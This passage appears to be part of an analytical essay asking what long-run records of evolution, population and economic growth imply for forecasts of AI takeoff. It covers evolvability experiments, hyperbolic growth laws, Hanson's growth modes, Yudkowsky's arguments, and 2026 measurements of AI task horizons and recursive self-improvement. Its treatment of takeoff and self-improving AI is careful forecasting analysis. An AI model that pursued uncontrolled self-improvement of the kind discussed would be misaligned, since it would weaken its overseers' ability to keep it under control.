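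That gene helps to switch cellulose production on and off. Cells sometimes add or remove a copy of a seven-letter DNA sequence near its beginning by mistake. Cells read genes in groups of three letters, so seven extra letters shift all the later groups and disable the gene. Removing the extra copy repairs it, and so does adding two more, since three extra copies make 21 letters, a multiple of three. The sequence therefore works as a reversible switch. These mistakes happen more often when there are more copies, and with six copies the mutation rate in this gene was about 10,000 times the original.

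The switch took many steps to evolve. Barnett and colleagues traced 548 mutations in 84 genes, many of which led to dead ends. Some mutations that restored the gene's function also made the cell read it more often, about 30 times as often by the end of the series. Frequent reading makes copying errors more likely, so mutations that had spread for their immediate benefit also helped the switch evolve. This partly answers the objection that evolvability brings no advantage when it first arises. Once lineages relied on the switch, the extinction rate per change of form fell from 26 to 10 per cent.

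The team then made the conditions harsher by starting 32 lineages with one extra copy, reducing the populations 30-fold and allowing only 24 hours per change. Every lineage that made its first change by losing the extra copy died out in the next round. After ten changes, the survivors had an average of eight extra copies, and some had 16.

The experiment is strong evidence that selection can produce a narrow kind of evolvability. The bacteria became better at switching between two forms they had already taken many times. Barnett and colleagues call their conditions contrived and expect such strict selection on lineages to be rare in nature. However, they think it occurs in disease-causing bacteria, which repeatedly face the immune system and have many similar switches.

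A faster switch may also have a wider benefit, because a cell that changes form early has more time to adapt in other ways. When a lineage used the switch to stop making cellulose, 21 per cent of the changes came with an additional mutation elsewhere, compared with 6 per cent for other routes. Tests indicated that at least some of these mutations were useful. But a faster switch is a single gain in speed, and nothing in the experiment made each later gain arrive sooner than the last.

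### Slowing gains and long quiet periods

In the longest-running evolution experiment, improvement has mostly slowed down. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from one ancestor and gave them the same sugar solution every day. After 50,000 generations they grew roughly 70 per cent faster than the ancestor in direct competition, but about two-thirds of this gain had come in the first 10,000. In 2013 Michael Wiser and colleagues found that a power law described the gains well. Such a curve has no upper limit, but each further improvement takes longer than the last.

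*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* follows the populations to 60,000 generations. The least fit population with a normal mutation rate had the most room to improve, but it improved less than any other population between 40,000 and 60,000 generations, apparently because it had become stuck with a combination of genes that left it few ways to become fitter.

High mutation rates did not keep rising either. According to *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, six of the twelve populations developed mutation rates about 100 times the original, but most of those six later evolved lower rates. A high rate helps while many beneficial mutations are still available, but after that most of the extra mutations are harmful.

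Some results from the same experiment favour the proponents. Akst reports in *Evolvability, observed* that the most successful strains were those with the greatest potential for further adaptation. Around generation 31,000, one population began to feed on citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. It could do so only because of earlier mutations, a clear case of one innovation building on others. A flask with a fixed diet is also a poor model of a world in which each innovation creates new opportunities. Still, the other eleven populations had not begun to feed on citrate by then, although they had the same ancestor and the same supply of it.

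The history of life contains much longer quiet periods. Complex cells appeared about two billion years after the first cells, and geologists call much of the time between 1.8 and 0.8 billion years ago the "boring billion". A hyperbola fits this slow period because it is almost flat so far from its final date. The information argument fits less well, because microbes had enormous populations and short generations throughout, and each could build on what its ancestors had evolved. Proponents can point to the poor fossil record or the shortage of oxygen, but the oxygen explanation means that something other than the stock of innovations set the pace.

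If accumulated information speeds up evolution, it does not do so in every lineage that accumulates it. Horseshoe crabs similar to today's lived some 445 million years ago, and fossil microbes about two billion years old look like living species. The DNA of these lineages has continued to mutate, and their chemistry may have changed, but the evolution of their bodies has not sped up.

A proponent can restrict the law to the leading edge of evolution, but biologists can identify that edge only afterwards, by asking which lineage produced the next milestone. For the canonical list of milestones, this means following our own ancestors. Kirschner and Gerhart's core processes can also limit change, because a process that every organ depends on is hard to alter. This may be one reason most animal body plans date from the Cambrian explosion or soon after.

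### More people, more inventions

A simpler theory covers the human part of the record. As Korotayev notes, citing the economist Michael Kremer, inventing an idea takes the same effort however many people use it. A larger population has more inventors, and everyone can share what they find. For most of history, better technology also let societies feed more people. Population growth and technological progress therefore sped each other up, which is the second-order feedback that produces a hyperbola.

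Kremer tested this in 1993 with a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. By about 1500, the Old World, the largest region, had the most advanced technology and the densest population, and the others followed roughly in order of size. The people of Flinders Island had died out. This is good evidence for the effect because the regions had hardly any contact with each other. However, there were only five regions, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals.

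Alexey Fomin connected population to Panov's list. According to Korotayev, he found that in the human period the world's population grew by about the same factor between one biospheric revolution and the next, somewhere from 2.5 to 2.8. The intervals between the revolutions shortened by a similar factor, which Panov had put at 2.67. If α is this factor and n the number of revolutions so far, the population is

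N = k·αⁿ,

where k is a constant. Combining this with von Foerster's hyperbola, N = C/(t* − t), gives

dn/dt = 1/[ln α·(t* − t)].

A hyperbolic population produces a hyperbolic milestone rate with the same final date. When α is 2.67, the constant 1/ln α is about 1.02. Korotayev's fit to Panov's list gave 1.886, but he had assigned each interval's average rate to the start of the interval. Fomin used the middle of each interval and got a value closer to 1.

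The idea works well for recent centuries. In 1500, the simplified population equation has 527 years left before its singularity in 2027. Dividing this time repeatedly by 2.67 gives revolutions in 1830, 1953 and 1999, close to the dates of 1830, 1950 and 1991 in Panov's English and Russian lists combined. By rough estimates, the actual population grew by a factor of about 2.6 from 1500 to 1830, 2.2 from 1830 to 1950, and 2.2 from 1950 to 1991.

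The match is a weaker test than it seems. In hyperbolic growth, the population grows by the same factor by which the remaining time shrinks. On Panov's list, the remaining time shrinks by a roughly constant factor from one entry to the next, so the population grows by a roughly constant factor too. Any list with the same spacing would give this result, whatever its entries were.

The population curve is also less secure than Fomin's derivation requires. Valentin Kononov, in an article on the "mysticism and truth" of the hyperbolic law, argues that the classic results rest almost entirely on estimates for 1650 to 1970, and that in other periods growth alternated with stagnation. Panov's English list has only two entries between 1650 and 1970, so the best population data cover very little of the series.

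In *Two breakthroughs per century per billion people*, De Vries offers a more direct explanation based on population. The figure in the title is the rate of milestones divided by world population, a ratio he found roughly constant over the last two thousand years. Even if population does not explain the whole acceleration, he argues, analysts should remove its effect before looking for other causes.

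The size of the constant is uncertain. Dividing Korotayev's equation for the canonical milestones by von Foerster's gives about one milestone per century per billion people, half of de Vries's figure. Neither value fits recent decades well. World population averaged about seven billion between 1995 and 2023, so de Vries's ratio implies about four new milestones and the lower ratio about two, but Modis counted one.

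If de Vries's ratio held, milestones would continue to arrive faster until the population peaked, and then at a steady rate if the population stayed level. This differs from both a singularity and Modis's forecast of ever longer waits. But the ratio could change, because the share of people who do research has changed, and the difficulty of what remains to be found may change too.

Population is therefore a plausible cause of acceleration since farming began, and perhaps for longer. Korotayev cites claims that the hyperbolic equation holds for the last one million or even four million years, though population estimates for such periods are little more than guesses. The equation gives a reasonable 215,000 people one million years ago, but it also gives about 400 at the Cambrian explosion and 54 at the origin of life, long before humans existed.

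Fomin's derivation could apply to organisms other than people, since he writes of "evolutionary units". Someone would then have to name a unit whose number grew by the same factor between the first cells, the first mammals and the first stone tools. Genera of marine animals are the nearest candidate, but Markov and Korotayev's curve for them becomes infinite 37 million years from now, so it does not give the final date that the milestone lists require.

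## What the long record adds to forecasts of AI takeoff

AI takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Forecasters disagree about when it will start and whether it will take decades or weeks, and several draw on the long record. Kurzweil uses it to support a date for takeoff. Robin Hanson uses it to estimate how fast the economy might grow after another jump like those that came with farming and industry. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses it to argue that intelligence does not get much harder to improve as it increases. Modis and Korotayev expect a slowdown.

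### Forecasts that continue a curve

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps his forecasts of human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. He uses the milestones only to argue that progress stays on its trend whichever technology is leading.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) describes asking Kurzweil about the weakest premise of this forecast. Kurzweil had a chart that extended Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to the point where a $1,000 computer would have a billion times the power of a human brain. Yudkowsky asked why the pace should stay the same once such machines existed. Kurzweil replied that machine superintelligence was exactly what would keep the trend going.

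Yudkowsky thinks this gets the dependence backwards. Chips improve as fast as engineers solve the problems, so faster engineers should produce faster improvement. If the researchers ran on the newest computers, a naive calculation would give 18 months for the first doubling in speed, 9 for the second and 4.5 for the third, with infinite speed after 36 months. He does not believe that figure, but he also sees no reason to expect the old trend to continue unchanged. That would require chips to become harder to improve at exactly the rate their designers became more capable.

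Because Modis treats all milestones as equally important, his method could register a takeoff only as a series of very short intervals, not as a single milestone that matters far more than the others. He also expects complexity to peak because entropy, a measure of disorder, should rise along an S-shaped curve from the Big Bang to the "heat death" of the universe, with complexity greatest near the middle. Even if this is right, the heat death is so remote that his argument gives no reason to expect a peak within the lifetime of the baby boomers, which is where he finds it.

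Korotayev's analogy with world population assumes that people will keep doing the inventing. If AI systems can do research, the supply of researchers depends on chips and electricity as well as on births. Hanson has modelled an economy of "ems", software copies of scanned human brains, in which buying hardware is almost the same as hiring skilled workers. In such an economy, falling birth rates would not slow invention.

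### How far the milestone line should move a forecast

Bayes' rule shows how much the straight line on Kurzweil's graph should change someone's mind. Suppose someone assigns a 10 per cent probability to a real law of acceleration and 90 per cent to selective listing, in which the compilers' choices and the decay of old records produce the pattern.

The line is very likely in both cases. If it would appear with a probability of 0.95 under the law and 0.90 under selective listing, the new probability of the law is

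(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.095/0.905 ≈ 0.105.

The line therefore raises the probability only from 10 to about 10.5 per cent, because the ratio of the two likelihoods is just 1.06. Kurzweil's fifteen lists do not help much either. If they were all independent, their ratios would multiply to about 2.25, which would raise the probability from 10 to 20 per cent. The real gain is smaller because the lists share sources and their compilers share a point of view.

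Even if a law of acceleration were real, it would not guarantee an AI takeoff. Suppose a rapid takeoff is 50 per cent likely if the law is real and 30 per cent likely if it is not. Raising the probability that the law is real from 10 to 10.5 per cent would then raise the probability of a rapid takeoff from 32.0 to 32.1 per cent.

Stronger evidence would have to be likely if the law is true and unlikely if the events were listed selectively. The table compares the line with two possible findings. The probabilities are illustrative, and each row starts from the same 10 per cent prior.

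| Evidence | Probability under a real law | Probability under selective listing | Ratio | 10 per cent becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern lists form a straight line | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 10.5 per cent |
| Judges who do not know the forecast find a new milestone in the predicted years | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5 | 36 per cent |
| Lists written in 1500, 1800 and 1900 end with the gaps that Korotayev's equation implies | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 | 57 per cent |

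Old lists would be so informative because selective listing predicts much shorter final gaps than the equation does.

A failed forecast counts against the law. With the probabilities in the second row, it would lower the probability that the law holds from 10 per cent to about 6. Korotayev's equation has arguably missed once already, since Modis dates AI about a decade after the predicted milestone. However, Modis knew the forecasts when he judged the date.

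### Whether the pace of change can jump

The long record's clearest evidence on AI takeoff comes from estimates of population and output instead of milestones. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits three growth modes to world output with an average error of 1.7 per cent, while the best hyperbola had an error of 10 per cent and implied infinite output in 2004. The modes have an advantage in fitting the data because they use eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola needs only two or three, but they also match what historians know about farming and industry.

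In the version he revised in 2000, Hanson placed an earlier mode before these three, the growth of the largest animal brains.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Times faster than the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 |

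The factors in the last column are similar, which makes the series seem to follow a regular pattern. If the next mode were faster by one of these factors, the world economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

The first of the three factors is the least secure. Hanson took it from estimates that the mass of the largest animal doubled every 70 million years, while brain size relative to body size doubled every 50 million. Brain size in this comparison scales with body mass to the power of 2/3, so the combined rate is

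1/50 + (2/3)/70 ≈ 1/34,

or one doubling every 34 million years. But the heaviest animals are whales and the animals with the largest brains for their size are humans, so the calculation combines records that different animals hold. Brain size is also not a form of economic output. Hanson acknowledges that the two are not directly comparable, and includes brains because people could not have built an economy before they evolved.

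Without the brain mode, only two jumps remain, and there is little data for the first. The period before 10,000 BC has only two population estimates, of about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. These are compatible with steady exponential growth, but two estimates can hardly distinguish it from other patterns of growth.

Economic growth rates have almost certainly jumped by two orders of magnitude at least once, since the world economy now doubles in decades and once took many centuries to do so. A plausible reason for such jumps is that a faster way of growing may be impossible until the slower one has reached a certain level. Hanson's blog post *Growth Mode Jump Example* describes a model in which small, isolated groups tend to lose skills over time. In this model, once people live densely enough, groups copy improvements from one another faster than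 they lose them, and culture begins to accumulate.

AI could be another threshold of this kind. The two past economic jumps make that possibility easier to take seriously, but they cannot establish that a third can happen. Physical limits or a shortage of useful discoveries could still prevent it.

### When the next jump might come

Hanson also used the modes to estimate when the next jump will come, assuming that it will happen after the current mode has increased world output by about as much as an earlier mode did. The hunting and farming modes give 1976 and 1996, both of which had passed before his revision. The brain mode gives 2072. Counting only the growth of each mode's own contribution changes the dates to 2067, 2075 and 2120. A simpler model, which adds the modes together, gives 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162.

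These dates span two centuries, and all come from one author using nearly the same data. Hanson tested the method by refitting it with data only up to 1900. The doubling time for industry hardly changed, at 6.4 years instead of 6.3, but the date when industry became dominant moved from 2020 to about 2060. He concluded that such models estimate growth rates more reliably than timing.

The growth rate in Hanson's preferred model may also be wrong. The model implies that the world economy should have been growing by about 5.5 per cent a year in 2020 and accelerating towards a doubling every 6.3 years. Official estimates for recent years are closer to 3 per cent, although they are not directly comparable with the series he used.

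In a December 2000 version of his paper, Hanson wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a new growth mode within the next century. That is a reasonable reading of so few cases, but it is too vague to help choose between a takeoff in 2030 and one in 2080. Fitted hyperbolas give more precise dates, but most of those dates have already passed.

### How abrupt it might be

In *The Growth Groove Game*, Hanson observes that past transitions between growth modes took much less than one doubling time of the old mode but longer than one doubling time of the new mode. The world economy has been doubling about every 15 years. If the next mode doubled it every two weeks, a transition that fit this pattern could take anywhere from a few weeks to several years.

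Hanson's 2000 paper illustrates a transition near the upper end of that range. The new mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4 per cent of its previous value in 2040 and by 6 per cent in 2041. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040. Hanson chose 2041 only as an example. The speed of the transition depends on his assumption that the new mode will interact with the present economy as industry did with farming.

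Yudkowsky argues from human evolution that improvements in intelligence did not become much harder to find as brains grew. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first animals to *Homo erectus*, but less than two million more to produce modern humans, and brain size grew at a steady or slightly rising rate during that time. If each improvement in intelligence had been much harder to find than the last, progress should have slowed, and other species should have come closer to catching up. Among the millions of poisonous species, for example, none has taken over by being far more poisonous than the rest.

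A critic can reply that natural selection would have favoured intelligence more strongly once hominids competed with one another mainly by being clever. Yudkowsky concedes that this selection pressure "almost certainly increased", perhaps by a lot. The record therefore does not establish that brains improved without a matching rise in selection pressure, or that they became easier to improve as they grew.

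He defends a weaker claim, that improvement did not become much harder. In population genetics, a mutation that raises its carrier's fitness by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population. If it succeeds, it takes about

2 ln(N)/s

generations, where N is the population size. A mutation with a 3 per cent advantage in a population of 500,000 has a 6 per cent chance and takes about 875 generations. With an advantage of 0.3 per cent, the chance falls to 0.6 per cent and the time rises to about 8,750 generations. If the benefits of a better brain had shrunk this much, its evolution would have slowed to a crawl.

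Yudkowsky argues from this that AI should not take long to cross the human range. If engineers needed 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished if they needed another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*. Evolution did most of its work before *Homo erectus*, and he expects engineers to get stuck in fewer places than evolution did because they can plan ahead.

The weakest premise is that success in evolution indicates how hard it is to improve a mind. A slightly cleverer ape may leave many more offspring simply because it outwits its rivals or attracts more mates. Yudkowsky accepts that such competition could exaggerate the benefits of a small gain in intelligence, and that an AI working on a hard scientific problem gains no comparable advantage from being only slightly better.

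AI systems have also not followed the path from ape to human, and their mix of abilities is hard to place anywhere between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. According to the system cards that AI companies publish with their models, recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complex debugging.

A more basic difficulty is that Yudkowsky's case for a rapid takeoff relies on AI systems doing something comparable to redesigning their own brains, which no hominid used its intelligence to do. The fossil record can count against the idea that intelligence always gets harder to improve as it increases, but it cannot show how strong the feedback would be if AI systems improved themselves.

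### Direct measurements in 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its measure, the "50% time horizon", was introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model with a horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take human experts two hours. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. The estimated growth per year rose from tenfold to seventeenfold, although the models were the same. The newest models are even harder to measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats values above 16 hours as unreliable, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours by the spring. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports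 a similar problem on tasks that models must solve without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came close to the limit of what the test could measure. Its horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, while the researchers had forecast 7 minutes for 2028.

AI can progress rapidly without driving its own improvement. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when acceleration would become self-sustaining, continuing without more staff, computing power or other outside inputs. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI increases research effort, and more research produces better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of its three links, and acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. They put the link from research to algorithms at about 1 and the link from algorithms to capability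 at 6.5. Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, would then have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, over a period in which its models improved by 16 points. That is 9 per cent per point, so the loop has a little over half the strength it needs. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point is rising. Other company figures also suggest a rise. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI rose a hundredfold in six months.

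All these estimates are rough, and lines of code are a poor measure of discoveries. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's contributors call its calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. Shortages of data, computing power or human judgement could also weaken the loop before it reaches the threshold. These measurements still bear on takeoff more directly than ancient dates do, because they concern the process that would cause it. Knowing the time between the Cambrian explosion and the first mammals does not help us estimate whether a better model makes AI research 9 or 15 per cent more productive. Researchers can also improve these estimates within months by running experiments or persuading companies to release more data.

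### Short trends and changes of regime

The best defense of the long record is that these measurements cover very little time. METR's series goes back only to models from 2019, and the estimate of the feedback loop depends on less than two years of progress. The pace has changed even in this short period. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the horizon grew about threefold a year before 2024 and has grown much faster since, and it predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. An economist in 1700 with excellent figures for harvests and population could have measured the farming mode accurately without suspecting that growth would become more than a hundred times faster.

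Hanson defends the use of history by appealing to what psychologists call the outside view. People predict the date they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they imagine each step. He argues that forecasters should likewise look at how earlier economic transitions went before trusting a detailed story about AI.

Yudkowsky answers with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that a pattern may hold only as long as the conditions that produced it remain. For example, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, but when the US Federal Reserve tried to exploit this by tolerating more inflation, employers and workers changed their expectations and the relationship shifted. Human brains stayed much the same through the farming and industrial eras, so growth rates from those periods may not apply to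 an economy in which the minds themselves improve.

The two arguments are more compatible than they look. The outside view is a reason not to assume that the present regime will last. If it does end, the Lucas critique implies that we can't assume the next one will resemble earlier transitions. Both arguments count against simply extending METR's curve, and the Lucas critique also counts against extending Hanson's modes.

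History suggests where to look for early signs of a new growth regime. Hanson points out that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. The whole economy later grew as fast as science already had. Computer hardware, which has doubled every one to two years for decades, might be a similar early sign today. But he adds that sectors growing faster than the economy almost always slow down as they become limited by its size, so one fast-growing sector is weak evidence of a coming jump.

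Researchers therefore need to measure the feedback as well as the speed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this with a "reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress becomes harder. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to further improvements that grow from one development cycle to the next. In this model, the number can exceed 1 before anyone sees AI progress accelerate, and progress can be fast even if the number never exceeds 1.

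Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. Fermi's team pulled out a control rod six inches at a time, and after each step the neutron level rose and then levelled off. Before the last step, of twelve inches, Fermi predicted that the level would keep rising. It doubled every two minutes until he shut the reactor down. He could predict the continued rise because he understood how many new neutrons each neutron produced. Someone extrapolating from the earlier readings alone would have expected the level to settle again.
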